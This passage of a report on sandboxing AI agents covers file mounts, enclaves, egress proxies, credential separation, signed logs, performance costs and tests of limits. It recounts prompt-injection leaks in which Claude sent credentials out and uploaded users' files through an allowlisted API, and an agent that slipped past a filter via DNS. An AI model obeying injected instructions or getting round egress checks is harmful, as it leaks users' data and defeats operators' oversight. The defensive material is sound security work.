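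Cowork offers three kinds of mount, and Sandlock's copy-on-write workspace is a fourth option. A program running in the workspace appears to change the original files, but Sandlock stores the changes separately until the operator accepts or discards them.

| Access | What the program can do | A suitable use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files | The refund policy |
| Read-write | Read, change and delete files | A temporary folder for calculations |
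| Read-write without deletion | Read, add and change files | A folder of claim notes with backups |
| Copy-on-write | Propose changes, including deletions | Product descriptions that an employee will review |

The claim notes need backups because a program can still overwrite them. Copy-on-write protects only files from overwriting and deletion, so discarding the changes can't undo an email or a payment.

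A symbolic link, a small file that points to another location, can lead outside a permitted folder. Suppose the sandbox may use `/work`, and `/work/latest` links to a private folder elsewhere. A check of the path's text alone would allow access because the path begins with `/work`. The software should first resolve the link to its real location, then check whether that location is inside the permitted folder.

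Anthropic learned to apply this rule in Cowork, and Leong's file gate needed the same correction. Even then, someone could change the link after the check but before the program opens the file. Sandlock reduces this risk by having the kernel enforce path restrictions when it opens the file.

### Protecting the agent from the machine's operator

A sandbox keeps code from harming the machine it runs on, but it doesn't protect the code from whoever controls that machine. If the shop runs its agent on a rented server, a dishonest administrator might read customers' messages, copy the agent's keys or change its refund rules.

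In a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, the processor isolates an area of memory so that even the host's operating system can't read or change it. The hardware can also attest to what is running there, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains. It computes a hash of the program and puts it in a signed statement. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect. A fresh nonce and the enclave's connection key tie the statement to the current connection, so an operator can't reuse an old statement.

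In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to show that an agent had run a particular guardrail, software that screens the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. They tested this method with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves.

1. The enclave loads a public program containing the guardrail and records its hash, *m*.
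2. The developer loads the private parts of the agent, such as its instructions. The hash does not cover these.
3. The agent answers a user's request *x* with a response *r*, and the public program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
4. The enclave's platform signs a statement containing *m* and *d*.
5. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the hash of the published program and recomputes *d* from the request and response.

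The user can then confirm that the published guardrail handled that response, even though the developer's instructions remain private. Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail in ten trials, the signed statement in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change, as it should when the hashes and signatures work correctly.

This does not prove that the response was safe. One guardrail in the experiments caught only 54% of the unsafe content in its test set. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get around it. Jin and colleagues recommend limiting the private part of the agent to text, so that it cannot run its own code inside the enclave. More generally, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* argues that a matching hash is good evidence only if somebody has audited the source code and others can rebuild exactly the same program from it.

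### Agents in protected hardware

Recent prototypes use TEEs for whole agents rather than single programs. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) describes one for phones and other personal devices. It runs the agent software, the model and third-party applications in separate confidential virtual machines, which the hardware protects from the device's operating system. Each company checks an attestation before sending its model, instructions or other private material to its own virtual machine. The companies therefore don't have to trust each other or the operating system.

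The user still has to trust the device, because messages pass through its ordinary interface before they reach the agent. Chips with the necessary Arm feature were not yet on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues ran their tests, so they ran an open-source prototype of the feature on an existing low-cost board. They reported less than 5.15% overhead, but performance on commercial chips may differ.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a system for cloud servers that combines a trusted execution environment (TEE) with sandboxes. The TEE is a confidential virtual machine that protects all the agents from the cloud operator. Inside it, each agent has its own sandbox and runs at a lower hardware privilege level than the software that enforces policies, so a misbehaving agent can't interfere with other agents or change the policies that apply to it.

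Omega also protects the model while it runs on a graphics processor, since an ordinary confidential virtual machine covers only the main processor's memory. Its attestation can identify the model, the instructions and the agent's code. Like AgenTEE, Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks on the hardware or attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing.

*When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey by Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), explains that protecting one part of an agent leaves the others exposed. The agent's memory store, tools or connection to a graphics processor may be outside the enclave. The survey found several hardware protections that seemed ready for specific uses, but no widely established framework that covered a complete agent.

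The model often runs outside the trusted execution environment (TEE) too. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that TEEs suit agents that run their models and tools locally, but are not enough on their own for agents that use a model through an online service. A TEE could hide the shop's keys and refund rules from its cloud provider, but every customer message would still go to the model provider. The shop would still need its policy gate and a sandbox for the agent's scripts.

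## Controlling what leaves the sandbox

The refund agent's scripts only do arithmetic, so the shop can run them without a network connection. Few agents can work that way. A coding agent fixing a bug in the shop's refund page, for example, has to contact its model, download software packages and return the finished code, and each of those connections could also leak the shop's customer list. Egress control restricts which network traffic may leave a sandbox.

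### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Limits on network access and file access don't work well without each other. Anthropic points out that an agent under an attacker's influence could use unrestricted network access to send out the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. With unrestricted file access, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The second danger comes from a Claude Code setting that turns off the file limits but keeps the network limits. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command could then rewrite a file that later commands run or read, such as a shell start-up file or Claude Code's own settings, and so gain wider access later. A project's own settings can't turn off the file limits, because the project may come from an attacker.

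File limits also help where egress rules have gaps. If the agent can't read a file, it can't send that file anywhere, even over a connection the operator has to allow.

Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox, so removing a website from the sandbox's list of allowed sites doesn't stop that tool from accessing it.

### One request through the proxy

In the usual design, programs in the sandbox have no direct route to the internet. They can reach only a proxy outside the sandbox, which makes connections for them. For example, if the coding agent runs an installer that needs a package from pypi.org, the public index of Python packages, the installer has to download it through the proxy.

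1. The installer tells the proxy which host it wants.
2. The proxy compares the name with an allowlist. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses or asks a person.
3. The proxy looks up the host's numerical address itself. It refuses addresses on the company's private network, and the cloud provider's metadata service, which can issue credentials to programs on a rented server.
4. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked. A second lookup might return a different one.
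5. The proxy passes data in both directions and logs the connection.

The address checks follow a design from Ghosh's *Tracekit Box* (2026). Simpler proxies check only the host's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that outside services change their numerical addresses, so an allowlist of those addresses would not be enough. Its framework denies all traffic by default and permits named hosts.

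A proxy is useful only if programs can't bypass it. Many programs use the proxy named in an environment variable, but some ignore the variable. According to Anthropic, the `fetch` function in Node.js, a common way to run JavaScript, ignores it by default. The sandbox therefore has to block direct connections. In *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under restrictions, a firewall rule rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from child processes.

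A DNS lookup, which turns a domain name into an address, also sends data out of the sandbox. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the training sandbox's network filter didn't cover. Allowing only the proxy to do lookups closes that route.

Because requests are encrypted, the proxy can usually read the name of the host but not the request itself, and it relies on the name supplied by the program making the request. Code in the sandbox can sometimes give an allowed name and reach a different host. An operator who needs a stronger check can use a proxy that decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again. Programs in the sandbox must then trust the proxy's certificate, but some accept only the website's own.

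### Using a credential without holding it

The coding agent also needs a credential to change the shop's code on GitHub. If the developer's GitHub token is in the sandbox, every program the agent runs can read it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which audited a healthcare company's agents, found 12 API keys in a shell start-up file.

Claude Code on the web, which runs coding sessions on Anthropic's servers, keeps the token outside the sandbox. As Anthropic described it at launch, sending finished code to GitHub took three steps.

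1. The git program in the sandbox contacts a proxy and presents a limited credential made for that purpose.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether the code is going to the branch (the line of development) configured for the session.
3. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

If injected text persuades the agent to print every credential it can find, the attacker gets only the limited one.

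Anthropic has since changed what the proxy checks. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* also said that a session could push code only to its current branch. In the later version, Anthropic says the proxy rejects branch deletions but doesn't limit which branches a session can update, so users who want that limit have to set branch protection rules on GitHub. A developer who relied on the launch description could leave the agent able to update the shop's main branch. The proxy still allows requests to GitHub's programming interface only for repositories attached to the session.

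The later version also extends credential separation to other services. A user can store a key and list the hosts it is for, and a proxy adds the key to matching requests after they leave the virtual machine. Storing a key usually also lets sessions reach those hosts, even if the network setting would otherwise block them.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the same arrangement, in which a proxy on the host writes the real key into each request and the sandbox sees only a stand-in value. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the gateway replaces the stand-in only after authorising the call, so a tool that bypasses the gateway gets no key. Sandboxes that share a machine also need a check to stop one agent from using another's proxy and the credentials behind it. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each sandbox a random token that it must present to its own proxy.

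A proxy can add a key to an encrypted request only if it can decrypt the request. As an alternative that avoids this decryption, Anthropic suggests a tool outside the sandbox that accepts a narrow command from the agent and makes the authenticated request itself.

The agent can still misuse a key that it can't read. Injected text could make the coding agent push harmful code to the shop's repository, and the proxy would attach the real token. Separating the key from the agent prevents the attacker from copying it and using it elsewhere or after the session has ended. To limit what the agent does during the session, the operator also needs to check its requests. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) describes one such check, a gateway that stands in for the central repository. The agent can commit, branch and merge there without its changes going straight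 to the central repository.

### Two leaks at Anthropic

In the February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic employee pasted in a colleague's prompt, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used that prompt, so the figure measures how reliably it worked, not how often such tricks succeed in general. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing.

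A file rule that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach or an egress rule that blocked the outside address could have stopped the leak, whatever the model did. The engineers also had to contain the prompt. Somebody posted it in the company's Slack for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The engineers added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

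The second leak happened even though the egress rule worked as written. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API, so its allowlist included api.anthropic.com. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

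Anthropic could not remove the domain from the list, so its engineers added a check on who sends each request. A proxy in the virtual machine now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's interface and passes only requests that contain the session's own token, so a request with the attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks certain headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

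The new proxy is inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. Where a request came from can be determined only inside the virtual machine. The drawback is that a program that took full control of the virtual machine could try to tamper with the proxy, which would be harder if the proxy were behind a separate boundary.

Anthropic's engineers now treat each allowlist entry as granting access to every function that anyone can reach at that domain, not just as a safe place to send data, as they once did. By that standard, many ordinary allowlists are broad. The default list for Claude Code on the web includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, which cover storage that other customers rent. *Caging the Agents* gives each type of agent a much shorter list, but the list for operations agents includes Slack's and Telegram's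 messaging services. Such a list still lets an agent send messages to strangers unless another check restricts which account it can post to.

Some traffic bypasses the allowlist. Anthropic warns that when a user sets a cloud session's network access to "None", Claude Code can still contact Anthropic's API, and data may leave that way. Connectors to outside services also have their own route through Anthropic's servers. The shop should list these routes alongside its allowed domains, because a user who selects "None" might reasonably believe that no data can leave.

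### Tracekit Box

Ghosh's Tracekit Box, an open-source system from October 2026, runs each job in a microVM with no network card. Data can leave only through a few channels to software on the host, which gets approval from a separate program, the signer, before letting anything important through. The signer applies a policy and signs a record of each decision. The agent can't reach the signer.

For an outgoing connection, Box runs the name and address checks described above, then requests the signer's approval. If the host isn't on the allowlist, a person must also approve the connection within two minutes after the signer does. Box looks up an unlisted host's name only after both approvals, because the agent could hide data in the name. On encrypted connections, Box also checks that the name the program gives when it starts the encryption matches the name it originally requested.

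Secrets stay on the host machine, and the agent sees a placeholder instead. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value in only one request header, and only when the request goes to one of the exact hosts the operator named. On traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the placeholder everywhere else. It also removes the real value from replies, in case a website repeats it.

The agent works on a copy of the developer's project that leaves out credential files. When the job ends, its changes come back as a patch, a list of edits to each file. Box parses the patch strictly and confirms that git would read it the same way. It then checks every file with the signer, confirms that the originals haven't changed, and writes the files itself. Changes to sensitive files, such as scripts that run automatically after the next push, need the developer's explicit consent. Box has no rollback,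 so if a write fails halfway, the developer gets a list of the files already written and has to repair the project by hand.

Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks on a real virtual machine, and all passed. The table shows seven of them.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Install a package from an allowed index | Succeeded |
| Contact a host off the allowlist | Waited for approval, then failed because nobody answered |
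| Contact the cloud metadata address | Refused |
| Send a secret to its permitted host in the correct header | The proxy inserted the real value |
| Send the placeholder in a different header | Blocked |
| Run a command that would stop the signer | Denied before it started |
| Find the project's credential file | The file wasn't in the copy |

The checks took 28.5 seconds, including downloading an image and starting the machine. Some of that time was deliberate waiting, and Ghosh didn't measure how much Box slows ordinary work.

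In a separate demonstration, Box produced 102 signed records, and the verification program accepted them all. They included 46 decisions, seven on commands and 39 on connections. Two other records covered refused access to the metadata address and to an unlisted host that nobody had approved.

Ghosh also used fuzzing, an automated test that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs. It found nine faults, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh fixed them all. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong website while the record showed only the right one. The weak point in the Cowork leak was also a custom proxy. Box adds about 25,600 lines of new code to a well-tested microVM, so more such faults would not be surprising.

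The 13 checks are scripted, and each covers one representative case. Nobody has yet tested a box against a capable agent told to escape. Box also doesn't use the extra confinement that Firecracker, its microVM software, offers for the virtual machine monitor. Ghosh calls this confinement the most important missing protection.

Box restricts which hosts an agent may contact but not what the agent may send them. Some allowed hosts fetch data from elsewhere on request, and the agent could use one to pass on the shop's files. Box's rules for secrets protect only the operator's own keys. Ghosh's design does not reject requests that use somebody else's key, so it would probably have allowed the Cowork leak. An operator who wants both protections would have to add Anthropic's check on the session token.

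### What a tamper-evident log adds

An ordinary log is a file, and whoever controls the machine can edit it. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable. In a simple version, the hash stored with each record covers both that record, *r*, and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If somebody edits record 40 in the log, its stored hash no longer matches. Recomputing that hash creates a mismatch at record 41, and so on to the end. An intruder with access to the whole file could recompute every hash, so the log also needs signatures made with a key the intruder doesn't have. It needs a signed closing record too, because otherwise somebody could delete the last few records and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid.

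Tracekit, the recording system that Box relies on, uses all of these. It exports each job as a bundle that anyone can check offline. For some entries, such as the use of a secret, the bundle contains a message authentication code and a size instead of the contents. A company could show the bundle to an auditor without revealing those contents, though the auditor would learn less.

A successful check shows that nobody has changed the records since they were signed. It doesn't show that the records were true when signed, because anyone who could use the signing key could have signed false ones.

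| Arrangement | Who could sign a false record |
|---|---|
| The signer runs under the same user account as Box | Any program running as that user, but not the agent |
| The signer has its own account on the same machine | An administrator, or anyone who controls that account |
| A witness on another machine also signs checkpoints | The same people, but the witness would expose changes to anything it had already signed |

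Every bundle in Ghosh's evaluation used the first arrangement, which protects the record from the agent but gives an outsider little protection from a dishonest operator. A customer who wants proof from the shop should ask for a separate signer and an independent witness.

If an agent could open a connection without going through Box, the chain would also still verify with that connection missing from the record. Box prevents this by blocking every other way out, but the bundle can't prove that the job ran in a box. Actions that stay inside the virtual machine aren't recorded individually either. If the agent starts a script that runs a hundred commands, the log shows only the command that started the script and whatever crossed the boundary afterwards.

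Even a complete and accurate log may not reveal that a call was harmful. In the Cowork case, the log would have contained a permitted connection to Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers write that once injected text has led an agent to leak data, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". A signature would prove that the call took place, but it would not mark the call as harmful or undo the leak. The engineers therefore prefer to inspect tool results before they reach the model, although inspection adds delay and misses some attacks.

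The log is more useful once somebody has another reason to be suspicious. After a leak, investigators can see which hosts a job contacted and which secrets it used, and they can rule out that an employee secretly altered the record. Software can also compare entries as they arrive. In the shop, one signed $149 refund for a false damage claim looks exactly like an honest one, but a third such claim in a year stands out, only because the shop kept a reliable record of the first two.

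## Measuring the cost in speed and usefulness

The sandboxes and proxies that limit a misled agent also hinder one that hasn't been misled. A sandbox takes time to start, and programs may run more slowly inside it. Some tasks fail altogether, and employees spend hours setting up and maintaining the system.

Benchmarks mostly measure start-up and running speed, because a computer can time them, but users seem to care more about how hard sandboxes are to use. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 33 people who ran, or had once run, coding agents in a sandbox, and only four said it was slow. Eight had struggled with networking, eight had needed to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Seven had stopped using sandboxes, and six of them said the security wasn't worth the effort. The survey was informal and reached mostly engineers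 and security staff, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

### Starting the environment

Published start-up times range from milliseconds to many seconds, largely because the tests include different things.

| Test | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock, one `echo` command | About 5 ms added | Uses programs already on the computer |
| Docker, the same command | Roughly 260 ms in total | Sets up a container after a warm-up run |
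| AgentBound, five MCP servers on a Mac | 89–321 ms added | Leaves out package downloads and installation |
| AgentBound, the same servers on Debian Linux | 181–433 ms added | Leaves out package downloads and installation |
| A container with three large Python packages | 17.4 seconds in total | Includes 15.0 seconds of downloading and unpacking |

A start-up delay of a few hundred milliseconds matters only if it happens often. If an agent runs 200 short commands and starts a new Docker container for each, start-up takes about 52 seconds in total. Sandlock would add about one second. If the agent keeps one container for the whole session, Docker starts only once, but each command can read whatever earlier commands left behind. Bühler and colleagues consider AgentBound's delay negligible because an MCP server usually starts once and then handles many calls.

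Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) got the 17.4-second result in *Readie* by timing a container whose image first had to be downloaded over a fast network link. Starting the container and loading the packages took only 2.1 seconds, so most of the wait was for software the agent's code needed, not for isolation.

It is hard for an operator to know which packages to install in advance. The researchers examined 6,833 sessions in which agents ran code over several turns. In 30.8% of them, the agent imported new packages after the first turn, because it chose each step only after seeing the previous result. In one session, the agent classified the sentiment of product reviews, then grouped the reviews by meaning, drew a chart and looked for common topics. Several of the later steps needed packages that the first had not used.

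One large image containing every common package avoids most downloads, but each new sandbox must still load the packages from disk. Readie instead uses snapshots, which are saved copies of a sandbox's memory with packages already loaded. Storing a snapshot for every combination of packages would take too much space, so Readie keeps a small set and chooses among them.

1. Before any requests arrive, Readie measures how long each package takes to load and how much memory it uses. It then analyses about 15,000 past scripts and picks the snapshots that save the most time within a storage limit.
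2. When a script arrives, Readie lists its imports and estimates how long the script would take to start from each snapshot.
3. It copies the best snapshot into a new gVisor container, loads any missing packages and runs the script.

The estimate for a given snapshot is:

start-up time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × (snapshot size in MB) + loading time of the missing packages

The constants come from timing 50 snapshots on the researchers' server. With these constants, the estimated start time for a 32 MB snapshot with four common data-analysis packages is about 0.42 seconds. If a script also needs XGBoost, a machine-learning package that takes 0.7 seconds to load, the total is about 1.1 seconds. Adding XGBoost to the snapshot would speed up that script but slow down every script that doesn't use it.

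The next table gives average times per script, calculated from the paper's totals. The unfamiliar scripts came from a separate agent that had no information about the ones Readie had analysed.

| Method | Start-up | Start-up and running the script | Start-up, unfamiliar scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install packages on demand | 17.1 s | 23.1 s | 19.9 s |
| One large shared image | 4.9 s | 11.1 s | 6.1 s |
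| A snapshot for each set of packages | 2.3 s | 9.1 s | 3.8 s |
| Readie | 0.8 s | 6.9 s | 1.9 s |

Readie started 3 to 22 times faster than the other methods, but its total time was only 1.3 to 3.3 times faster. When the researchers replayed code that Claude Haiku 5.5 had written for 1,084 benchmark tasks, start-up was about nine times faster and the total 1.3 times faster, which saved roughly 3.5 seconds per task. These totals leave out the time the agent spent waiting for the model, so a user would notice a smaller proportional improvement.

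The researchers chose Readie's snapshots using only data analysis code, so the snapshots suit that work. An operator whose agents build websites would have to choose a new set. Preloaded packages could also improve security, since a sandbox that already has the packages it needs can have fewer download sites on its allowlist.

### Memory held during model calls

Isolation also uses memory, particularly when every agent has its own microVM. The microVM is nearly idle while the agent waits for the model. Memory use jumps when a tool runs, and the host may keep that memory reserved after the tool finishes.

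Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) explain in *Tide* why the usual ways of recovering memory from an agent's virtual machine work badly. The host can move memory that looks unused to disk, but it can't distinguish the harness's data, which the agent will need again, from data left behind by a finished tool. The host can instead shrink the virtual machine, but the next tool may then stall or fail for lack of memory.

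Tide gives the harness and each substantial tool call its own block of memory. A helper program inside the microVM sends requests to the model and starts the tools, so it can signal to the host when each block is idle or finished. The host moves the harness's block to disk during long waits and discards a tool's block after the tool exits. The table compares Tide with an ordinary Firecracker microVM for three coding agents.

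| Agent | Memory held over the run | Harness time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% lower | 5.1% longer |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% lower | 1.1% longer |
| Codex | 34.2% lower | 1.9% longer |

The test replayed six tasks, with one recorded run of each per agent. The memory figures exclude memory already in use when the replay began, so a 45% reduction doesn't mean a server could hold nearly twice as many agents. The tools in these tasks used little memory, which suggests most of the saving came from the idle harness. An operator who runs the harness outside the microVM would probably save much less. Tide also requires changes to the guest's kernel, the virtual machine monitor and the harness.

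### Running inside the sandbox

*Caging the Agents*, which describes a healthcare company's plan for isolating its agents, estimates that gVisor adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds when a program opens a network connection, while a model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. It also estimates that reading a file from start to finish takes about 20 to 40% longer with gVisor.

Suppose an agent calls the model 30 times in a session and opens a new connection each time:

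- gVisor adds 30 × 2–5 ms, or 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.
- The model takes 30 × 500–3,000 ms, or 15 to 90 seconds.

Even with the slowest connections and the fastest model, gVisor adds only 1% to the time spent waiting for the model. If the agent keeps one connection open, the delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds occurs only once.

This calculation applies to an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, not to one that compiles a large program, runs a long test suite or searches gigabytes of logs. A job that spends ten minutes reading files would take two to four minutes longer. A program that opens 10,000 connections one after another would take 20 to 50 seconds longer. The estimates don't cover writing files or reading thousands of small ones, both common in software development.

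The paper does not explain how its author measured these figures. It also describes the gVisor set-up as the target of a migration, so the figures may not reflect daily use across all nine of the company's agents. An operator should time a typical job with and without the sandbox before relying on these figures.

Other sandboxes slow down different operations. Wang and Zheng found that Redis, a widely used database, ran as fast under Sandlock as without a sandbox, but at about 76% of that speed under Docker. But when Sandlock's supervisor has to approve each network message, a short exchange takes about 55 microseconds instead of 20, while Docker added no measurable delay to the same exchange. The extra 35 microseconds would not be noticeable in a model call, but would add 35 seconds to a program that made a million such exchanges in sequence. In tests of reading and writing files, reading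 settings and fetching web pages, AgentBound added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 on Linux.

For most agents, these delays and the microseconds it takes to check a compiled policy rule are small compared with the model's response time. Agents that do heavy local computing are the exception.

### Work that stops functioning

Some tasks fail because the sandbox lacks something they need. Warski compared Docker Sandboxes, which use microVMs, with Sandcat, which uses containers. An agent in a Docker sandbox can run tests that start containers. Sandcat can't safely allow this, because the agent's container would need network privileges that defeat the purpose of confining it. For a team whose tests start a temporary database in a container, this difference may matter more than start-up time.

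The microVM products in Prasakis's study run Linux, so on a Mac they can't test an app built for macOS. All five that Prasakis tested also failed to notify programs in the sandbox when someone edited a shared file on the host, so a tool that waits for that notice before rebuilding a web page might keep showing the old version.

The study compared the five products using 23 tests based on the complaints in the survey. Prasakis gave a pass if the product had a documented, built-in way to do the job.

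| Group of tests | Docker Sandboxes | SideKernel | Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing files (9) | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Networking (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Setting up and keeping changes (9) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Total (23) | 19 | 19 | 12 |

Prasakis developed SideKernel, wrote the tests and scored the results, and acknowledges the potential bias. Prasakis also planned to keep improving SideKernel in response to the tests, which would tend to raise its score over time. However, Prasakis scored one test in the competitors' favour. Three rival products passed the test for bringing in an outside file by using a command typed on the host, which the written test rules out. If Prasakis had applied the test as written, Docker Sandboxes would have scored 18 and SideKernel would have been the only product in first place.

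A more serious problem is that every test counts equally. Pasting an image into the agent's session earns one point, and so does allowing one chosen website while blocking the rest of the internet. Only SideKernel couldn't restrict traffic this way. It has a switch that blocks all outside traffic except Anthropic's API, so a coding agent that must download packages would need the switch off. The shop could reasonably reject SideKernel for that reason alone, even though it tied for the highest score.

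*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), a November comparison from Kudelski Security, covers Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox, as this study does. It also covers NVIDIA's OpenShell and nono, a process sandbox. Prasakis excluded process sandboxes, although many developers will be choosing between one and a microVM.

A sandbox's ease of use is a poor guide to how well it contains an agent. TNG Technology Consulting reported in *AI Insight #5* that it tested four sandboxes, two of them its own, against six types of attack. None blocked every attack, though the firm considered each better than no sandbox.

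### Staff time

Bühler and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how much work it takes to write permissions. Two researchers each spent eight hours, or about 20 minutes per server, reading the code and documentation of 24 MCP servers and listing the permissions each one needed. Using language models to generate lists for 296 servers under two permission systems cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per list. But someone still has to check the generated lists and choose the exact folders and web addresses each server may access.

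Maintenance continues after launch. The healthcare company found that its agents' machines had come to run different software versions, and that staff had applied some security settings to only some of the machines. Its network rules also needed periodic updates. When developers needed temporary access to new sites, someone had to grant the exceptions and remember to remove them.

Isolation can also make a product less reliable. Start-up failures in Claude Cowork's virtual machine led Anthropic to move the agent loop outside it and leave only code execution inside. The original design had a security advantage because no process outside the virtual machine could authorize a command to skip the sandbox. Developers also have to secure the loop's code separately now that the virtual machine no longer contains it.

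*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar division for Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Every command these agents run goes to a separate Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and hosts the user allows. The three prototypes use different isolation software but the same protocols, which could make it easier to replace a sandbox without replacing the agent.

The other operational problem with Cowork is that employers' endpoint detection and response software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so the security team has to collect Cowork's event logs and set up its own alerts. If an agent starts deleting files in a shared folder and nobody retrieves the log until the next morning, the log won't help them stop it. A company whose compliance rules require live monitoring might have to keep Cowork off some computers. Anthropic advises other developers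 to discuss this monitoring gap with customers early.

### How exceptions grow

When a sandbox blocks something the agent needs, the user may respond by allowing far too much. Software dependencies often trigger this, because tools store them in places the default rules don't cover. The personal blog post *custom coding agent sandboxing with nono* describes trouble between coding agents' default sandboxes and caches for Go, a programming language. The author kept compiled code and downloaded packages in unusual folders. After repeated problems like this, the author replaced the agents' own sandboxes with nono.

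Wang and Zheng found Sandlock easier to use. Common tools such as make, node and pytest ran without changes once the researchers had granted access to the tools' temporary folders. But finding the right folder takes a few minutes, so a user might instead allow the whole home directory, which takes seconds but exposes every password file in it. Similarly, a user whose download fails might allow access to the entire internet instead of adding one package site.

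Even a narrow exception can affect other computers. The Go user's folder of downloaded packages is synchronised between several computers, so if a sandbox could write to it, a malicious program might alter code that another computer later builds. Read-only access would avoid this but would prevent the agent from adding packages. A separate cache for the sandbox would let the agent add packages without changing the shared folder, but it would use some disk space and require repeated downloads.

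These interruptions will probably continue after set-up, since nearly a third of the sessions in Readie's data needed new packages partway through. The user will often be in the middle of a task and eager to get past the error. A sandbox can make the narrow fix easier by showing exactly what it blocked. In Prasakis's tests, only Docker Sandboxes listed the domains an agent had contacted, and it let the user allow or block each one while the agent was running. The shop could also record blocked requests during a trial week and have an administrator approve the legitimate ones before the whole team starts using the sandbox.

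Loosening a rule may be the right choice if the rule blocks too much useful work, as CaMeL's policies did on some benchmarks. Whoever makes the exception should record the reason and set an end date if the need is temporary.

### Letting the agent work unattended

Isolation can also save time when it replaces human approvals. If 15 of the 30 calls in the earlier session had needed approval and a person had spent ten seconds on each, the approvals would have taken 150 seconds, at least 1,000 times as long as the delay from gVisor. An agent that doesn't need approvals can also keep working while the person is away.

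Anthropic offers a ready-made development container for Claude Code for this purpose. Its engineers argue that a tight boundary lets an operator relax supervision, which is consistent with the drop in permission prompts they saw after adding a sandbox. INNOQ's *trust but sandbox* (2026) similarly calls running an agent in Docker Sandboxes without approval prompts "largely safe" when a microVM protects the host, file access is limited to the project folder, network rules restrict traffic and a proxy hides the credentials. It also warns that the product is young and still changing.

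That judgement depends on all four protections. Even with them, the agent can damage anything in the project folder, so the shop needs a copy of the folder elsewhere.

The saving also depends on which approvals the sandbox replaces. The shop's coding agent could edit files and run tests all night without approval, provided an employee reviews the finished change before it goes live. The refund agent gains less because its calculations already run without approval. An employee still has to read a customer's third damage claim of the year, since sandboxing doesn't reveal whether the claim is honest.

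## Testing that the limits hold

Suppose an employee asks the refund agent for $600 on an $80 lamp, and the agent replies that it can't do that. This is weak evidence that the policy gate works. The model may have declined by itself, in which case the gate never ran, or the refund service may have been down. The agent could also be wrong about what it did. To test the gate, someone has to send it the refund call directly and then check the shop's records.

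### A permitted and a forbidden attempt for every rule

Each rule needs at least two tests, one with an action it should allow and one with an action it should refuse. Testing the allowed action is necessary because a system that refuses everything, or has lost its network connection, would pass every refusal test.

Confusion between dollars and cents, like the kind AP2's documentation could cause, might make the gate refuse a valid $60 refund or allow an invalid $600 one. A tester who tried only valid refunds, or only invalid ones, could miss one of these bugs. Testing amounts close to the limit catches more mistakes, so for the $80 lamp the tester should also check that $80.00 passes and $80.01 fails.

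| Limit | Permitted attempt | Forbidden attempt | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund no more than the price paid | $60 on the $80 lamp | $600 on the same lamp | The order database and the payment processor's records |
| Read only the customer's own orders | The customer's order | Another test customer's order | The data the order server returned |
| Write only in the scratch folder | A new file there | A new file in the home folder | Both folders, viewed from outside the sandbox |
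| Contact only approved hosts | A package from the approved index | A test server that the shop runs | The test server's log |

The agent can't edit any of the records in the last column. The shop should run the network test against its own server because an error message inside the sandbox may look the same whether the sandbox blocked the connection or the website was down. The server's log shows whether anything arrived. Using test orders and a copy of the database keeps a failed test from costing money.

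Tests have to start where the agent's actions start. To test the gate, the tester sends calls directly with the agent's credentials, because the model might decline to make them. The calls should include requests with forged signatures or repeated nonces, and requests for tools the model can't see, because a server that only hides a tool may still run it. Anthropic tells users to test Claude Code's sandbox by having Claude run the test commands, because a command typed at the product's own shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox. If Claude offers to retry a blocked command without the sandbox, the user should decline.

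One run per case is enough to test a fixed rule, provided the tests are repeated after every change. A classifier needs many more runs, because one that misses nothing in 100 trials could still have a true miss rate of about 3%.

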